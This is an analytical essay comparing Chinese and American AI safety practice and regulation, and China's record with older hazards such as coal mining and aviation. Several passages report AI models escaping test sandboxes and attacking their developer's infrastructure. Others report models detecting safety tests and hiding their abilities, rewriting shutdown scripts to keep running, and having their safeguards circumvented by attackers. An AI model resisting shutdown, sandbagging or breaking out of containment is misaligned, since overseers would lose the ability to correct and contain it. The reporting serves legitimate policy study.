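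The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. Neo Research attributes the change to a broader improvement in ability. If so, the problem comes with better models and affects both Chinese and American developers.

Clement Neo, one of the founders, worries that a developer's own tests might not reflect how a model behaves in real use. A model might behave well only because it has recognised the test. It might also behave worse than it would in real use if it recognises a shutdown as fictional, because preventing it would do no harm. Concordia advised caution about its shutdown results because it often saw signs that V4 Pro recognised the tests. The true rate could be higher or lower than 40%.

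### The known incidents

The best-known incident with a Chinese model happened outside China. On 6 August 2026, the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests normally block a model's access to outside information, but Kimi K3 reached GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

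Frontier Security took the escape as a sign that the model's controls were inadequate, but others blamed the configuration of the sandbox, according to Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Both may be right, since the testers should have closed the gap and a well-behaved model would have stayed inside anyway. The episode provides little evidence about Chinese laboratories in particular, because The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) lists similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It does show that a model can escape a flawed test environment without being especially good at hacking.

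The two other notable cases happened during development. In one, the Alibaba-linked agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers had at least some working monitoring and later described the incident publicly.

The other is more serious, if MiniMax's account is accurate. The company says that during tests and training, its M4 model showed it could combine several software flaws to escape a sandbox, gain greater control of an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its internal defences. M4 also broke modern encryption methods that had no publicly known breaks, and it found and repaired many serious flaws in widely used open-source software. MiniMax hasn't made clear how much of this the model did unprompted, so it's uncertain whether the attack on its infrastructure was an accident or a successful test of ability.

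In both cases, the developers disclosed behaviour that they could have kept quiet, which is not what one would expect from Drexel and Kelley's account of Chinese secrecy. The state newspaper *Global Times* even printed MiniMax's findings, though it did so in English, which doesn't show that many people in China read about them. But MiniMax had a commercial reason to speak, because the story also advertises a very capable model. Nobody can count the incidents that developers in China or elsewhere have hidden.

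### Faults that appear after the weights are public

*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can change its safeguards as new risks emerge. Since no one can recall published weights, the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and a warning. The developer usually doesn't know who downloaded the old version, and each of those users has to hear the warning and choose to replace it. Some will have adapted the model and would have to repeat that work on the new version.

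The number of users affected could be large. A Mozilla report found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models from China. Most people who use a model through a marketplace run it on a hosting company's computers, and that company could quickly switch them all to a corrected version. Copies on private machines are a harder problem, particularly if they run agents that no one watches closely.

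In Concordia's tests, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk, when attackers kept adjusting their requests to get round its safeguards. Guardrails raised the model's resistance to such attacks by between 18 and 47 points, but a business that runs the downloaded model without its own filters doesn't get that extra protection. With its guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia tested.

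A company that wants to run agents safely therefore has to do some of the work itself. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. A bank could run an unguarded Chinese model safely by denying it access to anything important, and could have an accident with a well-tested American model if it were careless. Securing the whole system is a lot to ask of small companies that download a model because it is free.

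Publishing weights has safety benefits too. Outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and DeepSeek argues that this lets people check how its models behave. Defenders can run the model on their own computers, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI agent's break-in. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop capable models from spreading.

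Preventing accidents depends more on testing before release when developers publish their models for download. A closed developer can correct a missed problem the next day, so a late test still does some good, whereas people may mainly learn from a late test of a published model how dangerous their copy is. Only nine of the 857 Chinese releases had a published safety result by launch. Concordia's report on V4 Pro came out more than three months after 13 August, which seems to be the date in the model's name. If DeepSeek follows its new policy, it will run the most important tests before anyone can download its next model.

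### Whether Chinese developers are more careless

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is one of the few comparisons of Chinese and Western developers. The institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of reviewers to judge companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, no Chinese company was in the top three. But the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulations require, such as reporting incidents, and thought these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. They also found a persistent gap between companies' published safety frameworks and what they do.

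The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so the Chinese companies' lower standing may partly reflect how little they publish rather than how they act. Limited disclosure is still a problem, because foreign governments and customers can't learn from unpublished results, and it is what Drexel and Kelley would expect. But it is weaker evidence that an accident will start in China, because an engineer can fix a fault without announcing it.

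There is less evidence on testing, and it is more mixed. Chinese developers have taken part in CAICT's evaluations and DeepSeek has paid for a critical outside report, so they test more than SemiAnalysis could count. Nobody outside the companies knows how thorough the unpublished tests are, or whether managers take them seriously. In 2024 Angela Zhang worried that leading Chinese models had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous abilities. That is no longer true of DeepSeek's models, though it may still be true of others.

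Tests and incidents don't yet show that Chinese developers' practices make their models more prone to accidents. Chinese and American models have both left sandboxes and recognised when they were being tested. The clearest difference is that most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes a fault harder to correct. That is a business decision, and an American company that published an equally capable model would create the same problem. A government worried about this would do better to press for tests before open releases than to treat every Chinese model as suspect.

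A better test of safety culture is whether a developer gives something up when the results are bad. Among American companies, Liu reports that OpenAI says it recently paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic recently moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. MiniMax's limits on M4 are a Chinese example, and *Global Times* says that MiniMax and DeepSeek are among the companies delaying the release of their best models' weights. DeepSeek will find its policy harder to follow when one of its models reaches L2 or L3 and a rival is about to publish first.

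## What the Chinese state requires, and whether it would stop a dangerous system

DeepSeek can change its voluntary policy at any time, so much depends on what the Chinese state would do if a developer pressed ahead with a dangerous model. A Chinese regulator must approve public chatbots before launch, which people who trust China's institutional caution (the restraint that comes from laws, agencies and political incentives) can cite as evidence. But the regulator mostly checks what chatbots write, and accidents depend more on a system's capabilities.

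### One chatbot's route to approval

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has built a chatbot and wants to offer it to the Chinese public. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, it must first pass a security assessment and register. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe most of the procedure. (The lead author is James Zhang of Tsinghua University, not the legal scholar Angela Zhang.)

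1. The company trains the model. It needs no approval for this, or for letting its own staff use the result.
2. It prepares documents to show that its training data is lawful, that the people who labelled the data followed the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the chatbot after launch.
3. It tests the chatbot for 31 security risks, or pays an outside firm to do so.
4. It submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration, whose provincial office reviews them before the national one. The regulator can refuse to register the chatbot, and then the company can't launch it.
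5. After launch, the company must watch for unlawful output and correct it. The regulator can order it to suspend the service.

The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services it has registered but not those it has rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses.

The February 2024 version of the requirements shows what the tests cover. It has the same number of risks as the current standard, in five categories:

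| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial wrongdoing | 5 | Copying protected work, leaking trade secrets |
| Harm to people's rights | 7 | Damage to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive uses | 2 | Wrong or useless medical answers |

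Only some of the first eight risks on the list are political, so political content takes up less of it than critics sometimes imply. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

The 31 risks don't include the dangerous abilities that worry people about frontier AI, so the company doesn't have to find out whether its model can break into a computer network, help design a pathogen or copy itself to another machine. The 2024 version told developers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and named self-replication, malware and biological and chemical weapons, but the required assessment doesn't test for these.

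The pass mark also seems too low for answers that give working instructions for a weapon, though it may be sensible for rude or biased ones. Under the 2024 version, a company had to test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.

Still, Zhang and colleagues point out that a company that has run thousands of hostile questions through its chatbot has some of the staff and equipment it would need for harder tests. They also think the standard's numerical pass marks show that Chinese regulators are willing to set precise technical limits.

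### What the process doesn't reach

Registration comes too late for some accidents. The incidents with the agent ROME and MiniMax's M4 model both happened during development, when neither developer would have needed to register anything. A company that never offers its model to the public may never need to register it.

Open-weight models are another gap, because the Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and a laboratory that only posts its weights online may not have to register. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open-source AI among the main features of China's rules. Such exemptions help researchers and small companies, but they also loosen the rules for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

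*Regulation of AI* describes newer, broader rules for companion chatbots, which require a provider to repeat the security assessment after major technical changes, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A similar rule for agents would make regulators review a system again as it became more capable or more widely used.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A standards body has since mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to the newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These measures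 address accidents much more directly than the chatbot tests do, though it isn't yet clear how regulators will enforce them.

China has no general AI law that would combine these measures. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up its research into one. Several groups of Chinese scholars have written drafts. According to *AI Safety in China #20*, one draft added protection for whistleblowers in 2025, which would help reduce the fear of reporting that Hannah Kelley described.

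### The Governance Framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

The state's fullest statement about dangerous AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, said that AI might one day compete with humans for control. The later versions say more about what developers should do.

In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 called for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also found the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the danger that a flaw in one base model could spread to everything built on it. The proposed remedy was little more than a call for better assessment of such flaws.

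TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as having already happened. It describes models that refused to stop when users told them to, and that changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working. It also describes others that recognised they were being tested and hid their abilities, or that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It says agents with legitimate tasks might also start cyberattacks on their own and cause large incidents without warning.

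In the new version, TC260 also acknowledges that once an open model's weights are published, users can remove its safety mechanisms and no one can update every copy. It criticizes closed models too, because outsiders can't inspect their rules.

TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also wants to study agreed principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. In the same chapter, it gives development and safety equal weight but describes promoting AI innovation as the "first task". That stated priority hasn't changed since 2024, although TC260's account of the danger has become much more specific in two years.

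TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). On the same day, the foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", although Chinese officials evidently take some of the same dangers seriously when an American company isn't raising them.

None of the three versions is law. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of America's standards agency, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. There is some evidence for this, since TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after its release, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. But labelling also serves the Party's interest in controlling information, so a standard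 that made a company delay its best model would be a far better test of the state's priorities.

Tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro show that a wide gap remains between the framework and the binding rules. In Concordia AI's tests, the model often rewrote its shutdown script. TC260 had described this behaviour two months earlier, but nothing in the 31-risk assessment would have detected it.

### Xi Jinping's instructions and the five-year plan

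Xi Jinping's statements matter because officials treat them as instructions. In April 2025 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018 and said China needed ways to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. TC260's language in version 3.0 follows this closely, so the people who write standards have at least taken up the leadership's idea.

At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said the authorities should pay close attention to the risks in AI technology itself and those from its use. He also promised to balance development and security through better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

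That list comes almost word for word from the Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The proposals first call for spreading AI throughout the economy and then, in a single sentence, for strengthening AI governance with the instruments Xi later listed. They don't specify what those instruments should require of a developer whose model fails a test.

In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin called for China to soon build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Most of his worries are about misuse and foreign models, so such a system could be strict and still do little about accidents in Chinese laboratories.

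### Who would do the testing

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a state safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. The centre said existing frameworks fell short of what safety governance now needed. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six areas the benchmark will measure: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

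The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, presumably the same ones as in the chatbot standard. Its robustness tests could help prevent accidents, because they involve putting a model under stress and trying to get round its safeguards. But the published list doesn't include hacking, biology or self-replication. If the benchmark only measures the old risks more accurately, the state won't learn much from it about the dangers in version 3.0.

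Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry. Its formal relationship with the government is unclear.

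CnAISDA represents China abroad, and it can also bring experts together and advise officials. Several of its members test models, but in mid-2025 the association did not appear able to demand a model from a company or block a release. Singer and colleagues think its real influence may come from its leaders, who include Andrew Yao, the State Council adviser Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. That influence could be considerable, but they would still have to persuade others to act.

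Little suggests that CnAISDA's powers have grown since. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion of safety evaluation and critical infrastructure, which fits its role as a convener. Two days earlier, China had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. The newsletter *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that this organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main voice on AI safety abroad.

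Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* recommends talking to the Cyberspace Administration and the bodies under it about mandatory testing. That is sound advice, because the Cyberspace Administration can already refuse a launch and would mainly need to change what it tests for.

### Emergency response, and what happens before the emergency

China has a well-developed system for dealing with disasters, which has officially included AI since the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. The plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. The post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* infers that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The list is weak evidence for that, because governments plan for many things they don't expect and the plan gives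 no timetable.

The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and in September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and they recommend automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase could involve for a frontier developer:

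| Phase | Aim | What Zhang and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely | Set danger thresholds and decide in advance what to do at each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Notice trouble early | Test models regularly and watch data centres for AI copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Restrict or suspend the model and report the incident |
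| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from it | Investigate without blame and rehearse past incidents |

Most of China's AI measures deal with content before launch or incidents after they start. Zhang and colleagues find that China lacks proactive measures to reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development, which they compare to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Such preventive measures matter most for accidents that unfold in minutes, or when a pathogen would otherwise have left the laboratory before anyone could respond.

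One proposed remedy is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits to specific precautions once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Twelve companies around the world had published one by December 2025. Under the proposal, the Cyberspace Administration would register a new model only if its developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The regulator could set the danger levels itself or let developers choose them. At a minimum, a policy would have to cover several levels beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company would have its precautions planned before it reached them.

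The idea is practical because it adds two requirements to a procedure that companies already follow. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also built a set of tests that regulators could adopt. But if the requirements were tied to registration, a company could still build a dangerous model for its own use, and might still be able to publish weights, without applying for anything. A law that applied to developers whatever they did with their models would be stronger, and Zhang and colleagues raise this as another option.

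Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the policies work only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure, and that companies that audit themselves may under-report. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make the commitments compulsory.

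The no-blame investigation may be the hardest part to carry out in China. It relies on the people closest to a failure being able to describe it honestly without being punished, and Drexel and Kelley's account of Chinese disasters centers on people who could not do that. The four phases were already part of Chinese law when COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan, and a better plan for AI would still depend on the same kind of local reporting.

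### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The hopeful view is that gaps in the rules don't matter much, because the Chinese state can stop a company overnight whatever the rules say. Others expect it to act too late, because it puts growth first and bad news is slow to reach its leaders. The crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 is the best available test of these views, because it shows how the government treated powerful companies that it had spent years encouraging.

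| Target | When the practice began | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's online consumer lending | About 2015 | Halted its record share sale in November 2020, two days before trading |
| Alibaba's exclusive deals with merchants | 2015 | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 |
| Didi's unlawful data collection | 2015 | Removed its app from stores in July 2021, then fined it about 8 billion yuan in 2022 |
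| Private tutoring companies | Before 2010 | Banned profit from teaching core school subjects in July 2021 |

The starting dates for Alibaba and Didi come from the regulators' own decisions. Once Beijing had decided to act, it stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale within days and wiped out most of the private tutoring business with one announcement. No American agency could have done either so quickly. These cases are strong evidence that the Chinese government could shut down an AI service.

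These cases are also evidence that the state can be slow to act. Alibaba and Didi broke the rules for five years or more, in plain view of users and competitors, before the state punished them. Frontier models change within months, so a government that took even one year to respond to a dangerous practice in a laboratory might be dealing with a very different model by then.

Ant is the best evidence that the Chinese state would stop a dangerous system. Regulators worried that the company's lending could endanger the financial system, and they intervened before anything collapsed. But they did so days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly attacked them, so it's hard to tell how much of the decision was caution and how much was retaliation. If officials act because a company has offended them, they may be slower to stop one that has a dangerous model but hasn't.

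Even a warning may not be enough. The Cyberspace Administration reportedly urged Didi to postpone its New York listing, but the company went ahead. The state then punished it severely, which presumably made other companies listen more carefully. Punishment afterwards was good enough for a share listing, but it would be little use once a model's weights were on thousands of computers abroad.

The essay *Local detours on a narrow path*, on how AI treaties might fail, describes a similar pattern in AI regulation. It cites a 2025 report that found enforcement to be campaign-style, "selective and uneven", and dependent on what the state or the Party wants at the time. An agency that follows the leadership so closely can be extremely effective when the leaders are alarmed, but it is less likely to stop a national champion on its own judgement while they are asking for growth. Angela Zhang had this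 worry about China's AI laws.

The state responded better in a smaller and more recent case, acting within weeks and without waiting for a disaster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. By February the industry ministry was warning about it through its vulnerability database. In March China's computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

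OpenClaw was an easy case in some ways. Its users were complaining and experimenting in public, the government's own data was at risk, and the restrictions didn't take away a leading Chinese laboratory's main product. Even so, the restrictions are evidence that Beijing doesn't always wait until the damage is done. The state seems to react fastest to visible dangers that threaten the state itself.

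Beijing is better placed to stop some of these accidents than others. It could probably shut down a chatbot within a day if the chatbot was visibly causing trouble on a Chinese company's servers. It would have much less chance of stopping a fault that a laboratory had noticed but not reported, and very little chance of stopping copies already abroad. Reporting rules help somewhat. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but someone in the company still has to decide that a strange test result is an incident.

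### What binds American developers

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's very similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 the president issued an order opposing state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues explain that generally only Congress can override them.

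| | China's registration rules | California's and New York's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI to the Chinese public | Large frontier developers |
| What they must assess | Mostly content, rights and reliability | Catastrophic risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Can the government refuse a launch? | Yes | No |
| What they must publish | Little about dangerous abilities | A safety framework that they then have to follow |

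California's law addresses the dangers in this dispute more directly. It also covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, which China's registration rules leave out. Developers must tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York will generally allow 72 hours for safety incidents.

The American laws are weaker than China's in their power to block releases and in their penalties. Neither California nor New York can stop a company from releasing a model that the state considers dangerous. California's law caps penalties at $1 million and New York's at $3 million, while China fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021.

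California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. The company was still testing the agent and hadn't released it to the public. China's registration rules wouldn't have applied at that stage either.

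## Whether China's record with other hazardous technologies is a guide to AI

Safety depends heavily on what engineers and officials do when they notice a problem, whatever the rules require. Outsiders can rarely observe this, so Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley look for clues in how China has handled older hazards. Their method is reasonable if the disasters they chose are typical and AI resembles the industries where those disasters happened.

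### What failed in six disasters

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley present their cases as one pattern of recklessness and cover-up. The pattern looks less uniform when prevention, reporting and response are considered separately.

| Disaster | Prevention | Reporting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-selling, 1990s | Failed: collectors pooled sellers' blood and injected part of it back | Failed: local officials suppressed warnings for years | Very late |
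| Rocket crash, 1996 | Failed: a guidance fault, with people living beside the launch site | Doubtful: foreign witnesses disputed the official death toll | Engineers found and fixed the fault |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Difficult: the virus came from animals | Failed for months | Strong once the leaders admitted the outbreak |
| Wenzhou train collision, 2011 | Failed: badly designed signalling and poor supervision | Mixed: the public knew at once, but censors limited coverage | Clumsy at first, then effective |
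| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, 2018 | Failed: he got round ethical review | Failed: he hid the work until foreign journalists revealed it | Quick: officials stopped him and a court jailed him |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Unknown, like the origin of the virus | Failed for weeks | Harsh, and effective at first |

Most of the figures for SARS and COVID-19 are accurate. Drexel and Kelley's SARS totals match the World Health Organization's. The first patients fell ill in November 2002, China told the WHO in February 2003, and officials in Beijing kept hiding cases until April, when the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong exposed the cover-up. The least certain figure for COVID-19 is the number of people who left Wuhan, given as seven million, since the city's mayor put it at about five million.

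The claim that at least a million people caught HIV through the blood trade has much weaker support. In 2005 China's health ministry, the WHO and the UN's AIDS programme estimated that 650,000 people in China were living with HIV, about 69,000 of them infected by selling or receiving blood. The estimate excludes people who had already died, and the ministry was not a neutral source. Still, a million is at the high end of a very wide range of estimates.

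Drexel and Kelley also say foreign outrage turned the government against He Jiankui. Foreign pressure surely mattered, but more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned his experiment in an open letter on the day the news broke. Several American scientists had known of his plans and said nothing in public.

### Whether the reforms worked

Drexel and Kelley claim that reforms after China's toxic toothpaste, poisoned infant formula and Wenzhou train collision had "limited impacts on public safety", but Wenzhou is a poor example. The crash killed 40 people. A government inquiry blamed the design of the signalling equipment as well as the staff, and 54 officials faced punishment. Beijing slowed the trains, paused approvals for new lines and in 2013 abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways. The high-speed network has since grown from under 10,000 kilometres to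 about 50,000. No later crash appears to have killed a passenger on it, although a train that hit a landslide in 2022 killed its driver. The buried wreckage from Wenzhou was dug up within days after a public outcry, though Drexel and Kelley describe it as still underground.

Other reforms also had effects. A 1998 law banned paying people for blood used in transfusions, and volunteers now give nearly all of it. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, which seems to conflict with Drexel and Kelley's remark that new legislation left loopholes for such work. After the 1996 rocket crash, engineers from American satellite companies helped review the failure, and China's Long March rockets then flew for more than a decade with very few problems. (Washington later penalised the companies for passing on technical knowledge without permission.) But spent rocket stages still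 fall near Chinese villages, so people there remain at risk.

Drexel and Kelley's strongest example is SARS. After that outbreak, the government built an online system for hospitals to report unusual diseases directly to the national disease-control agency. But when COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, local health officials kept control of the early reports, and the system didn't give the intended warning. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani 2022) cites estimates that up to three times as many people died early in the pandemic as China announced.

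China seems to have done well when a reform meant better equipment or a rule an agency could check for itself. It did badly when the reform relied on local officials to report news that could end their careers.

### Coal mines: far fewer deaths, and many hidden

Four Chinese industries with a serious potential for accidents have better records than Drexel and Kelley's list of disasters would suggest.

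| Industry | Earlier record | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 3.85 deaths per million tonnes in 2001 | 0.045 in 2025 |
| Airlines | Nearly a dozen deadly accidents in the 1990s | From 2010 until March 2022, no crash with more than five deaths |
| High-speed rail | 40 deaths at Wenzhou in 2011 | No passenger deaths in later crashes, apparently |
| Nuclear power | First reactor in 1991 | About 60 reactors and, officially, no event above the lowest level of the international scale |

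Coal has the longest series of figures. *Secret tunnels and unregistered workers*, a BBC report by Koh, cites a tally by the economist Nie Huihua of an average of 5,853 deaths a year in coal-mining disasters between 1980 and 2010. In 2018 the number was 333, although output had more than doubled. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* gives a figure for 2025 that implies about 215 deaths at an output of roughly 4.8 billion tonnes.

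American mines are still safer. Figures from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, show five deaths in 2025 for 523 million short tons of coal, which makes the Chinese death rate per ton about four times as high. In 2024, when there were 11 American deaths, it was about two and a half times as high. Part of the difference is geological, because a much larger share of American coal comes from open pits.

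Mine owners and officials have strong reasons to falsify the Chinese figures. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) compiles 180 cases of concealed or understated accidents from official, court and media sources. It reports that cover-ups continued at large, legal mines after the government had closed many small ones, and that courts and agencies rarely imposed the tougher penalties for concealment. After a blast killed 35 people at the Lijiawa mine in 2008, mine officials moved the bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, and the disaster stayed secret for 85 days.

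Some of this concealment is a side effect of safety policy. Beijing gives local officials targets for reducing deaths and ties their pay and promotion to the results. The targets encourage officials to take safety seriously but also give them a reason to lie about deaths. Senior officials are also answerable for large death tolls, so they may tolerate or even demand false reports from subordinates.

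Cover-ups can't account for the whole improvement. The official death rate fell about 48-fold between 2001 and 2019. If the true rate hadn't changed, and mines had reported every death in 2001, they would have had to hide about 98% of deaths in 2019. If they hid half that year, the true rate would still have fallen 24-fold. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, also concludes that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement. He credits economic development and changes in the labour market, but considers the state's commitment central to how quickly it happened. Yang and colleagues can't say what share of accidents mines conceal, because their collection contains only cover-ups that were eventually exposed.

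A gas explosion on 22 May 2026 at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province illustrates both sides of the argument. It killed 82 people, more than any Chinese mining accident since 2009, according to Chen and Woo of Reuters. Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026) describes how the operator mined unauthorised areas, sealed them off during inspections and kept two sets of drawings. Miners said people silenced gas alarms or covered the sensors. Of the 247 workers underground, 103 carried no locator card, and one worker told a Chinese news outlet that the company had banned the cards because they would expose the illegal mining. Fortune (2026) reported that rescuers lost time because the blueprints they were given didn't match the tunnels.

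Regulators had put this mine on a list of mines with severe hazards in 2024 and penalised its owner twice the next year. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures* that the county's party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion and is now under investigation. Ding, an expert quoted by China Daily (2026), called falsification the most dangerous problem in mine supervision and said, "The scariest part is when problems cannot be discovered."

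Beijing then accepted a loss of coal output to look for similar mines. Safety checks after the blast helped cut June output by 9.7% from a year earlier (Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026)). One Shanxi county offered up to 2 million yuan to anyone who reported a hidden mining area, and state newspapers covered the falsification in detail. This response is quite unlike the indifference that "disaster amnesia" would predict.

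China does punish some of the people responsible for accidents. In October 2026 the Hunan provincial government published its investigation of a fireworks factory explosion that had killed nine people 16 months earlier, and held 32 officials accountable (蔺, *32 public officials punished over deadly fireworks blast in Hunan*, 2026). The same week, courts sentenced 41 people over fatal accidents at iron mines, for offences that included bribery and failing to report accidents (China Daily, *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents*, 2026). Severe punishment makes managers more careful, but it also gives them more reason to hide the accidents that do happen.

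### Why flying became safer

Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world in the 1990s. By 2007 their recent fatal-accident rate was lower than America's or Europe's, and Boeing calculated that their overall accident rate had improved about tenfold since the mid-1990s (Pasztor 2007, *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*).

Chinese aviation's safety problems became public early. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported that in 1993 state newspapers openly blamed airlines for expanding too fast and making pilots work overtime. In 1994 the regulator let the public learn of scores of near-accidents, including some in which pilots shut down engines in mid-flight. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, and foreign passengers, insurers and manufacturers all want to know why it crashed.

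Foreigners also had leverage over Chinese aviation and expertise to share. American regulators could have barred unsafe Chinese airlines from landing in the United States. Boeing worried that crashes would hurt its sales, so it trained Chinese pilots and air traffic controllers for free and helped rewrite the country's aviation rules. China could copy rules that already worked elsewhere.

Even so, serious crashes continued until 2002, when the leadership put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the aviation regulator. Fuller emphasises in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that Yang had the power to shut down airlines and faced a clear threat of losing his job if safety didn't improve. Yang restricted new airlines, let foreign investigators visit crash sites and allowed an international industry association to audit every Chinese carrier and publish its findings. Fuller draws largely on Pasztor's reporting,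 so the two accounts are not independent, but the later record supports them. *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines* (McDonald, 2022) reports that the March 2022 crash of a China Eastern jet with 132 people aboard was the first Chinese commercial crash since 2010 to kill more than five people.

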